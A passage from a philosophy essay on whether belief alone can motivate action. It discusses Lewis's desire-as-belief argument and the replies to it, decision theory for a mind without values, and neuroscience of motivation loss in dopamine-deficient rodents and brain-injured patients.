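Gibbons would say that handing over the pill is the reasonable thing to do. But his argument about commitment applies to people who leave a pill on purpose, and he restricts it to things one is in a position to do for a reason. If Humeans are right, a pure intellect never does or omits anything on purpose. It would sit beside the pill without having decided to, so it would not contradict its belief that it ought to move. The argument therefore applies to a pure intellect only if it can act for a reason, which is what the two sides disagree about.

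For Finlay, an intellect that wants nothing isn't looking for ways to bring anything about, so it could know that handing over the pill would spare the patient and not be motivated to do it. Sinhababu's answer would depend on how the intellect was made. If it reasoned as he thinks we do, it would keep believing that it ought to help and do nothing, but if it reasoned like an Angel, that belief would give it a desire to help, and it would hand over the pill. Neither result would refute his theory, which is only about human beings.

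## What decision theory says about desire as belief and about a mind with no values

Decision theory offers a more exact way to ask whether the intellect's belief that it ought to hand over the pill could function as a desire. The theory describes a rational agent with two sets of numbers. Her credences, written P, are her degrees of belief, from 0 for what she is sure is false to 1 for what she is sure is true. Her value function, V, measures how much she wants each thing to be true. Both apply to propositions, which are sets of possible worlds, the complete ways things could be.

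In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, V(A) is an average of the values of the different ways A could come true. The weight of each way is its probability given A. If S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, then

V(A) = P(S₁ given A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ given A) × V(A and S₂) + …

Suppose Nora has the patient's pill. She thinks he will sleep through the night with probability 0.9 if he gets it and 0.2 if he doesn't. She values his sleeping at 1 and his lying awake in pain at 0. Giving him the pill has a value of 0.9 and withholding it a value of 0.2, so according to decision theory she should give it. Someone who wanted him to suffer could have the same credences and decide to withhold the pill.

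The American philosopher David Lewis thought that this was what Hume meant. In *Desire as belief II* (1999), first published in 1996, Lewis reads Hume as holding that belief is the slave of desire, and restates the view as the claim that our actions serve our values according to our credences. His earlier paper, *Desire as belief* (1999), first published in 1988, begins with an opponent's example. Your department has to hire either Neiss, a sensible and fair-minded old friend, or Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that you have a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people just as warm ones can. Such a desire is what Hume called a calm passion. But the opponent can answer that the cold desire just is the belief about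 what would be good, and Lewis set out to refute that answer mathematically.

### Lewis's equation and its refutation

For every proposition A, Lewis supposes, there is another proposition Å (pronounced "A-halo"), which we can read as "it would be good if A were true". The Desire-as-Belief thesis is that a rational agent wants A exactly as much as she believes Å:

V(A) = P(Å).

This makes sense only if values lie between 0 and 1. Hájek and Pettit (2004) emphasise in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the thesis also treats Å as fixed, whoever is thinking about A and whatever she later learns. If the thesis were true, a rational agent's credences would settle her values. A rational intellect that was 0.9 sure it would be good for the patient to have the pill would want him to have it to degree 0.9, and so would not be a pure intellect.

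Lewis's argument of 1996 asks what happens when the agent learns that A is true. By the usual Bayesian rule, her new credence in anything is her old credence in it given A, so her credence in Å becomes P(Å given A). But V(A) stays the same, because it was already an average over the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. (Lewis assumes that she values each complete possible world just as much as before.) If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, then

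P(Å given A) = new V(A) = old V(A) = P(Å).

So her confidence that A would be good can't depend on whether A is true. An agent's credences might happen to meet this condition, but they can stop meeting it when she learns something else. Let A be "the patient gets the pill", and suppose a nurse whom Nora trusts tells her that if he doesn't get it, it would have been good if he had. This amounts to "A or Å", and it rules out only the possibility that he doesn't get the pill and it wouldn't have been good if he had. Nora removes that possibility and scales up her credences in the other three in proportion.

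| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A and Å | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| A without Å | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Å without A | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 |
| P(Å) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| P(Å given A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the nurse spoke, both quantities were 0.5, as the thesis requires. Afterwards P(Å) is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, but P(Å given A) is still 0.5. Nora's desire hasn't changed either, because the nurse ruled out no world in which the patient gets the pill. If V(A) was 0.5 before, it still is. Nora is now more confident that the pill would be good than the thesis allows, given how much she wants him to have it. To keep the thesis, she would have to stop updating her credences in the ordinary way, and Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis.

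Making the equation less strict doesn't help much. Hájek and Pettit point out that the two sides can differ widely in either direction, so the argument also works against the weaker claim that desire is only close or proportional to belief about the good. Lewis allowed for trivial exceptions, such as an agent who is certain about everything. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) summarize their own version of the result in their title, *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference*. The indifferent agent is the relevant case for a pure intellect.

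### What the nurse could have taught her

One response, from Robert Williams's *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), is to question the nurse's remark. Williams accepts that learning may follow the Bayesian rule but doubts that every proposition can be learned on its own. "A or Å" is strange to learn because it connects what happens with what would be good without settling either.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) develop this suspicion into a formal model. They split each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and calculate the world's probability by multiplying the probability of its facts by the probability of its values. If A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative, learning any fact then leaves P(Å) unchanged. The desire-as-belief thesis survives as long as the agent learns only facts and we apply the thesis only to factual propositions.

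This suits a belief such as "pain is bad", which no discovery about the patient should change, but not "it would be good for the patient to have this pill", which Nora should stop believing if she finds out that the bottle contains poison. Bradley and List themselves think that the least objectionable form of the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the facts. The value of a less specific proposition, such as that the patient gets the pill, would then have to come from Jeffrey's averaging rule.

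### Expected goodness

John Broome had already proposed something similar in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), where he argues that a rational person wants a thing as much as the goodness she expects from it. Let G₁, G₂ and so on be the propositions that the world is good to degree 1, 2 and so on. Then V(A) is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by its probability given A. Suppose Nora thinks that if the patient gets the pill, the world has a 0.7 chance of being good to degree 10 and a 0.3 chance of being good to degree 4. Then she should value his getting it at 8.2. The nurse's remark doesn't cause a problem for this equation, because both sides depend only on the worlds in which he gets the pill, and the nurse ruled out none of them.

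Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. They would still disagree about what makes a world good, which for a Humean is ultimately what people desire. The proposal also gives rationalists less than they wanted. Williams notes that it concerns only beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, and that it is natural to want a belief such as "giving this money to charity would be good" to motivate as well. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, challenges Broome's thesis by proving that it and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

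Believing that A would be good may just be expecting things to be good if A is true. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Desire-as-Belief implies this, so P(Å) must equal P(H given A), where H is the proposition that something good is the case. P(Å) would then already be conditional on A, so learning A could not change it, and the table would be wrong about how A and Å are related. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question.

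But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no fixed proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one about updating, and that the 1976 result is disputed. If the result is correct, however, Campbell has shown that the thesis requires a proposition that can't exist, which is at least as bad for the thesis as Lewis's own refutation.

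A single agent could still have credences that match at a given time. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz imagines Frederic, whose only basic desire is for the world to be as it ought to be. Suppose Frederic thinks this could happen in either of two ways. If the first way comes about, things are certainly as they ought to be, so by the equation he is sure that it ought to come about. But things might also be as they ought to be without it, so he must give some credence to the claim that it ought not to come about. He therefore has to take seriously the possibility that the same thing both ought and ought not to happen. Schwarz finds it odd that such an innocent desire should commit anyone to believing in moral dilemmas.

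### A goodness that moves with the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but look for a way to avoid its conclusion. The proof assumes that Å stays the same while Nora's credences change. If "it would be good if A were true" can express different propositions for different agents, and for the same agent at different times, then Å might change after the nurse's remark in the way needed to bring P(Å) back to 0.5.

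Lewis had foreseen this and called it "too easy". For nearly any number V(A), there is some proposition with a matching probability, and calling it Å doesn't make it a claim about goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that some familiar theories of ethics specify how the proposition varies. On a subjectivist theory, "it would be good if the patient had the pill" means roughly that the speaker approves of his having it. Two people who seem to disagree about the pill would then only be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit answer that if people assume their minds work alike, they can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that someone has made a mistake.

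Even if that is right, on the subjectivist version no belief about goodness gives a pure intellect a first desire. The intellect approves of nothing, so if it knows this about itself, it believes that nothing is good in the subjectivist sense. The equation then holds with zero on both sides.

Their other proposal is that the right act for someone might be the one with the most expected good by her own credences, with goodness itself the same for everybody. Which act counts as right would still change as she learned things, so Lewis's proof would not apply. A pure intellect could believe that handing over the pill was right in this sense without already approving of it, which is the kind of belief a rationalist needs. But avoiding Lewis's proof doesn't settle whether the belief would bring a desire with it.

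### Causal decision theory

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek (1997) suggest that Lewis used the wrong measure of desire. They argue that his opponent can escape Lewis's argument by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what an act would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for.

The difference shows up in Newcomb's problem. You may take an opaque box alone or with a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave the clear one. Taking both boxes can't change what is in them, but it is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. If you think there is a 50% chance that the million is there, the causal value of taking both is $501,000. Once you learn that you have taken both, you expect little more than $1,000. So an act's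 value can change when you learn that you have done it, but Lewis's proof assumed that it doesn't.

Lewis was a causal decision theorist about which acts to choose, but he thought Jeffrey's V was the right measure of how desirable something is. Williams argues that replacing V with a causal measure wouldn't save the thesis anyway. An agent might already know how everything causally depends on what she does, and be unsure only about other matters. For her, the causal weights are the same as Jeffrey's, so Lewis's refutation works again, and the thesis was supposed to hold for every rational agent.

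One version of causal decision theory does escape. It gets its weights from counterfactual conditionals, so that Å can be read as "if A were true, things would be good". Williams rejects it because of a game with the devil. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. If you play, you flip a coin many times, and you go to hell if it lands heads every time but get two sweets otherwise. On some leading theories of conditionals, it is simply true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time, so on this version of decision theory hell gets no weight and you should play. That seems a good reason not to rest the thesis on this version.

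### Whether learning a thing changes how much one wants it

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, find the same assumption at fault within Jeffrey's own theory. The assumption, which they call Invariance, is that learning that A is true does not change V(A). But V(A) is usually interpreted as how welcome the news that A is true would be, and nobody is excited to hear what they already know. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, being told that you will is worth little to you, though being told that you won't would be devastating.

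Jeffrey sets the value of "A or not-A" at 0 because it is certain whatever happens, and so is never news. By his averaging rule, that value also equals P(A) × V(A) + P(not-A) × V(not-A). Suppose P(A) is 0.5, V(A) is 10 and V(not-A) is −10. If P(A) rises to 0.9 and the gap between the values stays at 20, V(A) must fall to 2 and V(not-A) to −18. As P(A) approaches 1, V(A) approaches 0.

How damaging this is to Lewis depends on what we hold fixed. He kept the value of each complete world the same, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson keep the value of a certainty the same and let the numbers assigned to worlds change. They agree that the ranking of worlds need not change. Stefánsson acknowledges in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey and James Joyce accept a thesis that implies Invariance, but he argues that Invariance conflicts with assumptions of decision theory.

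Dropping Invariance doesn't rescue the simple thesis. Suppose Nora becomes certain that the patient has had the pill and also that it was good. P(Å) is then 1. But she is already certain that he has had it, so V(A) must be the neutral value, the value of any certainty. The thesis therefore makes the neutral value 1, the top of the scale. Since the neutral value is an average of V(A) and V(not-A) for any A, everything she is unsure of must then have that same value.

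Bradley and Stefánsson raise another objection, which doesn't depend on learning. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and are drowning. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, so the thesis implies that your desire for this is close to 1. You should want both saved about twice as much as you want Ann saved, in the sense that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. But no credence can be higher than 1, so your credence that saving Ann would be good could be no higher than one half. With six friends in the water, your credence for each could be no higher than one in six. The thesis treats a stronger desire as a more confident belief, but a stronger desire is often a belief that something is better.

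The natural repair is to let goodness come in degrees and to match desire with the expected degree. Bradley and Stefánsson show that such a thesis is consistent with Jeffrey's theory if the content of the propositions about goodness can change as the agent learns. Their position is close to Hájek and Pettit's. Almost every approach rules out Lewis's original idea of a fixed proposition, "A is good", that a rational agent believes exactly as much as she wants A.

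Lewis's theorem has limited bearing on the dispute about motivation. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean could accept Desire-as-Belief, if it were true, as a norm of rationality. The norm would describe how a rational agent's desires match her beliefs about goodness, but it wouldn't imply that those beliefs are desires or that they move anyone. Smith allows that reason may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. So a pure intellect that believed it would be good to hand over the pill, but placed no value on doing so, would violate the norm, and the Humean could still predict that it would not be moved to act. Lewis's theorem also doesn't count against a rationalist such as Dancy, who never said that degrees of desire equal degrees of belief. As Williams observes, the formalism doesn't specify what kind of mental state plays the role that V describes.

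### A mind that values everything equally

One way to represent a mind with credences and no desires is with a value function that gives every possible world the same number, c. Jeffrey's rule then gives every proposition the value c, because an average of equal numbers is that number. Running downstairs, staying in the chair and walking into the flames all have the value c, so the theory permits each of them.

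Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, discusses a monk imagined by Eriksson and Hájek who gazes across a valley at Mount Everest and has credences but no preferences. A bet that pays $1 if the mountain is Everest and nothing otherwise is worth p × V($1) + (1 − p) × V($0) to him, where p is his credence that it is Everest and V is the value he gives each outcome. If both outcomes have the value c, the bet is worth c whatever p is. A second monk who doubted that the mountain was Everest would have no preferences either.

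Most formal theories exclude such an agent by assumption. Jeffrey requires at least one good proposition whose denial is bad, and Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage have conditions with a similar effect. They wanted to recover an agent's credences from her preferences, so they needed her to have some. Their axioms therefore show where their method applies, and are poor evidence that a mind without preferences is impossible. Elliott is inclined to think that the monk is conceivable.

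A constant value function also shows why indifference is an exception to Lewis's theorem. If V is always c, the Desire-as-Belief thesis requires the intellect to have credence c that any given thing would be good. If c were between 0 and 1, learning that one thing would be good would raise that credence to 1 but leave the thing's value at c, so the thesis would fail. The intellect could therefore satisfy the thesis reliably only if it were certain that nothing would be good or certain that everything would be.

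### What information is worth to it

Decision theory puts a price on evidence by comparing how well an agent expects to do with it and without it. Suppose she can make an observation before she acts. If she doesn't, she picks the act with the highest value on her present credences. If she does, she will see one of several results e, and will pick whichever act is best given that result. The value of the information is

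[sum over e of P(e) × (highest value of any act given e)] − (highest value of any act now).

Suppose the woman in the burning house knows that exactly one staircase is clear, and thinks it is equally likely to be the front or the back one. Getting out is worth 1 to her and being trapped is worth 0. She can expect 0.5 if she chooses blindly and 1 if she looks first, so looking is worth 0.5.

For the intellect, every act has the value c given any result, so the sum is P(e₁) × c + P(e₂) × c + …, which equals c because the probabilities add up to 1. The best act without looking also has the value c, so looking adds c − c = 0. The calculation is the same for any question, however important to us, and for any evidence, however conclusive. The intellect would not mind how much time or money an inquiry took either, since spending them would not lower the value below c.

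In active inference, by contrast, a system with a flat prior still sought information because its scoring rule rewarded learning. Jeffrey's rule contains no such reward. An agent who wants knowledge for its own sake puts a higher value on worlds in which she knows more, so her value function is not constant.

Since the value of evidence to the intellect is zero rather than negative, the calculation gives it no reason to avoid evidence. The rule for updating credences doesn't involve V, so if smoke comes under the door, the intellect's credence that the house is on fire should rise just as ours would. Smith's account implied that a pure intellect would not try to work out whether it ought to leave. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that it would have no preference between working this out and not doing so.

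### A mind with no value function

We might instead say that a pure intellect has no value function at all. This differs from giving every outcome the same value, which still involves comparing the outcomes and judging them equal. If V is undefined, Jeffrey's formula has no values to average, so neither an act nor a piece of information has any value, not even a value of zero.

The rule "choose an act with the highest value" then neither permits nor forbids anything, because no act has a value. With a constant V, it permitted every act. This difference depends partly on how we word the rule. The rule "never choose an act when a better one is available" forbids nothing in either case, because no act is ever better than another.

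An undefined V seems closer to the idea of a mind with no desires, since a constant V still implies that the mind views all outcomes as equal. But both fit the definition, since a mind that values all outcomes equally has not set any of them as a goal.

Neither description implies that the intellect would keep still. Sitting in a chair is one of the options, and it does no better than the others. Lewis's statement of the Humean view leaves room for this. Without desires, he says, we would never be moved more to do one thing than another, and whatever happened then would be "entirely unmotivated". A program that has to output an option with the highest score will output one even when all the scores are equal, and which one depends on how it breaks ties.

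If the man in the burning house really had no desires, he stayed in his chair because he was already sitting there and nothing got him up. His indifference explains why he wasn't moved to leave, but it doesn't explain why he stayed, since he had no preference for staying either. He would have been just as indifferent in the street if a reflex had carried him there.

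## What happens when the brain's motivation systems fail

Hume and most of his successors based their arguments on healthy people, in whom knowing and wanting usually occur together. If the two depend on different parts of the brain, damage to one part should sometimes leave the other working. Neuroscientists have caused such damage in rodents, and strokes, tumours and poisoning have caused something similar in people.

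### Mice that starve beside food

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that cells deep in the brain release into several regions, including the striatum, which helps select and start actions. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, describe mice that cannot make dopamine. They disabled a gene needed to make it, then restored the gene in the cells that make a related messenger, noradrenaline. A few weeks after birth, the mice hardly moved and stopped feeding. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, they die at about three weeks. They starve even with tasty food in front of them. An injection of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, makes them active within minutes, and they eat more than ordinary mice. A few hours later the drug wears off and they stop.

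A mouse in this state might not want the food, might be unable to get to it, or might not know where it is. To try to find out which, Richard Palmiter's group gave these mice caffeine, which gets them moving and eating without restoring their dopamine. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2005 experiment in which the group put the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On caffeine, the mice entered the arms at random. When they picked the right one, they ate all the food, though they took about three times as long to approach it as mice on L-dopa. The researchers then gave the caffeine-treated mice L-dopa, and on the first day the mice preferred the arm with the food. They had evidently learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, but that knowledge had not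 affected which arm they entered.

This is the clearest case in the animal research of knowledge without the usual motivation, and it is what a Humean would expect. The result didn't carry over to a harder task. In 2006 the group trained ten of the mice, on L-dopa, to press two levers for food, then changed the task so that only the lever marked by a blinking light delivered it. For twelve days, five mice had L-dopa before each session and came to prefer that lever. The other five had caffeine and showed no preference. When one of their presses produced a pellet, they wandered around the chamber before finding it, while the mice on L-dopa collected theirs within about five seconds.

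All ten mice then received L-dopa for another twelve days. If the caffeine group had already known which lever delivered pellets, they should have pressed it from the start. They improved gradually, so they probably hadn't known, but they improved faster than the other group had and may have already learned something. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the long delay between pressing the lever and getting a pellet may have kept the mice from connecting the two. If so, their lack of motivation also limited what they learned.

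A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that these mice have no motivation to eat. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) filmed six mice one day after their last L-dopa, six mice three days after it, and six normal mice. During the first six hours of the night, the groups without dopamine put their mouths to a soft gel food about as often and for about as long as normal mice did, but they took in much less of it and lost weight. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped normal mice from eating but had no significant effect on the dopamine-deficient mice, so a mechanism that doesn't depend on those receptors may have kept them at the food. With six mice per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it suggests that the mice mainly lose the ability to seek food and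 eat enough of it, rather than all interest in food.

In *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice*, Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2005) found that these mice also came to prefer the compartment where they had received morphine. A mouse without dopamine still has preferences, so it is not a pure intellect, though it behaved like one in the maze.

### The price of effort

Other experiments lower dopamine without removing it. The American psychologist John Salamone gave rats a choice between ordinary chow, which was free, and a food they liked better, which they had to press a lever five times to get. Healthy rats get most of their food by pressing. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* reports that after a low or moderate dose of a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, rats press less and eat much more of the chow, so they haven't lost their appetite. Salamone's group also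 found that such drugs don't change which food rats prefer when both are free.

The group got similar results in a maze where one arm held more food behind a barrier. Rats with little dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, tended to settle for the smaller portion in the other arm. They chose the larger portion when the experimenters removed the barrier, and they climbed the barrier when the other arm was empty, so they were able to climb and knew where the food was.

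We can describe this with a value function. Suppose a rat values the better food at 10 and the chow at 6, and the effort of pressing normally subtracts 2. Pressing is then worth 8, so the rat presses. If low dopamine makes the effort subtract 5, pressing is worth only 5 and the rat eats the chow instead. With no chow on offer, it still presses, because 5 is better than nothing. On this account, the drug makes effort weigh more heavily without changing the rat's desires for the foods. A mind that valued every outcome equally would not choose the larger portion even when nothing blocked the way.

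Raising dopamine has a matching effect. *Putting desire on a budget* describes experiments in which mice with extra dopamine worked in longer bouts for a sweet food, but the food made up no larger a share of what they ate. Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues (2026) show in *Effort, timing and choice* that the details depend heavily on the task. A drug that raises dopamine had no effect on rats in the standard five-press task, but it made them press more when each reward took eight presses and followed a 30-second wait and a light. A drug that depletes dopamine impaired rats in both versions, but it had no effect on mice in the harder one, even at a very high dose.

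One of their findings fits the Humean theory particularly well. Pressing the lever produced no food for nine days, and the rats almost stopped pressing it. The researchers then gave them the dopamine-raising drug, but the rats did not start pressing again. A stronger drive towards food doesn't move a rat to press a lever it has learned is useless, just as a desire doesn't move anyone to act without a belief about how to satisfy it.

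### Enjoyment without pursuit

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that enjoying a thing and going after it depend on different brain systems, though philosophers tend to treat them as two effects of one desire. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), their evidence came from 28 rats given a toxin that attacks dopamine cells. They analysed the 12 that never resumed eating and had to be fed by tube. Three of these had lost more than 99% of the dopamine in both measured parts of the striatum.

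The researchers ran sugar solution or bitter quinine into the rats' mouths and scored slow-motion film of their faces and paws. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sweet tastes, and gape at bitter ones. The rats that would not eat showed as many signs of enjoying sugar as healthy rats did, and they showed more when the solution was stronger. Berridge and Robinson also tested whether these reactions were only reflexes, which the lower brain can produce without any evaluation by the rest. They paired a pleasant new taste with a salt that makes rats ill, and the rats began to react to that taste with disgust, so learning still affected their responses.

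They concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" but not for "liking", using quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. On their account, "wanting" turns a representation that is "mere information" into something that attracts the animal. Evidence from increasing dopamine supports their conclusion. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003), mice with 70% more dopamine than usual at their synapses showed more "wanting" of sweet rewards but no more "liking".

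Robinson and Berridge (2024) also review evidence from humans in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about such things. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a salt solution or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They insisted that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

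Not everyone accepts that pleasure is unaffected. Rats lick sweet liquids in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when the liquid is less sweet. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* notes that blocking one family of dopamine receptors also shortens the bursts, as if the liquid had become less enjoyable. Facial reactions don't show this effect, and researchers have not settled why the two measures differ.

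On Rachel Cohon's reading, Hume held that believing a pleasure is coming can produce a desire for it. If Berridge and Robinson are right, their rats are a problem for this view. The rats still enjoyed sugar and could learn that a taste had turned nasty, but they pursued nothing. Nobody tested whether they expected to enjoy food they could see. But the mice in the maze knew where food was and ate it when they reached it, so an animal can probably know where food is, enjoy it, and still not go to it. The separation of pleasure from pursuit also complicates Sinhababu's method of using feelings to look for desires, because a rat's pleasure in sugar would suggest a desire for it even though the rat doesn't try to get any.

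### People who act when somebody asks

In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three people who did almost nothing of their own accord after surviving poisoning of the brain. All three had damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that include the striatum and the globus pallidus. They had little or no difficulty moving, and their intellectual functions were normal. When somebody stimulated them, their inertia went away for a while. Laplane called the condition a loss of psychic self-activation. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes patients with this condition as staying quietly in one place all day, without speaking or taking any initiative.

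Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a 26-year-old kitchen aide, LD, for three years. He had spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. When he woke, he didn't talk or start any activity unless someone prompted him. He didn't complain, though he agreed that he was ill and that his voice and memory were poor. He could speak louder for a moment if the doctors asked him to. When they questioned him directly, he said that his mind was completely empty and that he had no feelings. He thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation, but the doctors never managed to provoke any.

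Other patients give similar reports. Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen wrote in 1983 about a woman who lay silent for weeks after a stroke in the inner part of her left frontal lobe. She had akinetic mutism, a condition in which patients are awake and follow things with their eyes but scarcely move or speak. When she recovered, she said that being unable to talk had not distressed her, that she had had nothing to say, and that nothing had mattered.

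These reports suggest that people without motivation may stop thinking as well as acting, and so be much less like a mind that goes on reasoning in its chair. But we should be careful with the reports. A patient who answers a question about his thoughts is thinking because somebody prompted him, and he may not remember thoughts he had an hour earlier. LD also counted and checked things compulsively, so his mind can't have been blank all the time.

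It is also hard to say why these patients respond to requests. A pure intellect would have no wish to please a doctor, so on the Humean theory it would ignore him. Either the patients still have some calm desire to cooperate, which can't lead to action until someone makes a request, or a request can set off an action without any desire. The researchers didn't look for signs that would decide this, such as whether LD was sorry when he failed to do what someone had asked. If the man in the burning house were like LD, a neighbour could probably get him out by telling him to stand up and walk.

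The condition also differs from being unable to carry out an intention. In 2025, *Action-mode subnetworks for decision-making, action control, and feedback* suggested that in abulia, a severe loss of initiative, the brain may fail to set the goals that lead to action. People with Parkinson's disease who freeze while walking, by contrast, have already formed an intention but can't start the movement. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder*, from 2026, describes a patient with akinetic mutism after strokes in both sides of the globus pallidus who had none of the usual movement problems, so paralysis doesn't explain why such patients stay still.

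But patients become inactive for different reasons. The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois proposed in 2006 that apathy has three forms, which *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes. Some patients no longer connect feelings with what they do, which Levy and Dubois link to the lower and inner frontal lobes and the lower striatum. Others can't work out a plan, because of damage to the outer frontal lobes or the upper part of the caudate nucleus, a region of the striatum. Laplane's patients have the third form. They fail to activate themselves, and their damage is often in the globus pallidus. Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, found no consensus about how the emotional form works in that disease.

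LD also had trouble planning, and a patient who can't plan is poor evidence about motivation. He scored an average 99 on a test of reasoning with patterns, but when asked to name words by their first letter he managed 3, where healthy people manage about 16. Over the three years, his scores for indifference and lack of drive improved by about three quarters, and he began to choose films, go shopping and dream again, but his planning hardly improved. Riveros and colleagues cite one patient with damage to the lower globus pallidus who lost motivation but could still plan, and another with damage to the upper part who could no longer plan well but still did things unprompted. Single patients with untidy injuries can't prove that the two functions are wholly separate, but together these cases make it hard to believe that a loss of drive is always a loss of intelligence.

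### A man who gave the right answers

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, has a different result. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had been a respected husband and father before surgeons removed a large tumour and much of this region with it. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He would compare menus, seating plans and atmosphere, drive past to see how busy each place was, and still fail to decide.

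In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR still understood social life by giving him problems on paper. He had to think of ways out of an awkward situation, predict what would follow from an action, find steps towards a social goal, and discuss moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio later recalled that EVR listed a good range of options and then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

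The philosopher Adina Roskies used EVR and patients like him to argue against motivational internalism, the view that, necessarily, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. On this view, self-interest may outweigh the motivation, but the motivation must be there (*moral judgment and motivation*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (Roskies 2003) presents internalists with a dilemma. They can weaken their view until it is no longer interesting, for example by limiting it to practically rational people and then counting anyone who lacks the motivation as irrational. Or they can make a substantial claim, which the patients show to be false because they judge correctly what they ought to do but are not moved to do it.

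When healthy people see disturbing pictures, they sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. Damasio's group found in 1990 that patients with ventromedial damage lacked this response when they simply looked at such pictures. Roskies relied partly on this finding to argue that the patients lacked the motivation that normally goes with a moral judgement.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that internalism is a claim about the judgements people make on the spot about their own situation, such as "I ought to tell her now". EVR's answers about invented characters don't show that he made such judgements when his own marriage was at stake. He may have been like a chess player who knows the rules but misses a threat in her own game. Kennett and Fine also doubted that the skin response measures motivation. In Damasio's experiment, it returned when the patients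 had to describe the pictures aloud.

They seem right about the gap in the evidence. Saver and Damasio tested one man, on paper, and nobody recorded what he thought he ought to do when he behaved badly. But the reply works only if there is a way to tell whether a patient has made the right kind of judgement without checking whether it moves him. McDowell's followers faced the same problem with the depressed woman who still recognised her duty to her uncle.

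Michael Cholbi went further and denied that these patients have moral beliefs at all. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that Cholbi's own commitments require him to attribute such beliefs to them to explain their behaviour. Roskies's view is more plausible, because EVR had used moral words competently for decades and still gave sensible reasons for his moral claims. However, his judgement may not have been entirely normal. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six patients with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several. Leary (2017) also disputes Roskies's reading of the neurological evidence in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*.

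EVR is a poor model of a mind without desires. He remarried and started a business, which LD could not have done. He also had trouble with money and his career, so his problem was not specifically a failure to care about morality. He resembles a pure intellect mainly outside the restaurant, where he could predict what each choice would be like but could not rank them.

If Roskies is right and a patient sincerely judges that he ought to apologise but isn't moved at all, then he has kept the judgement and lost the motivation, so the two are not one inseparable state, at least in him. But his motivation before the illness need not have come from a separate desire. The damage may have destroyed a standing desire to do right, as a Humean would suppose, or it may have stopped the judgement itself from producing a desire. We could not learn which of these happened from a scan of the dead cells alone.

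### Schroeder's theory of desire

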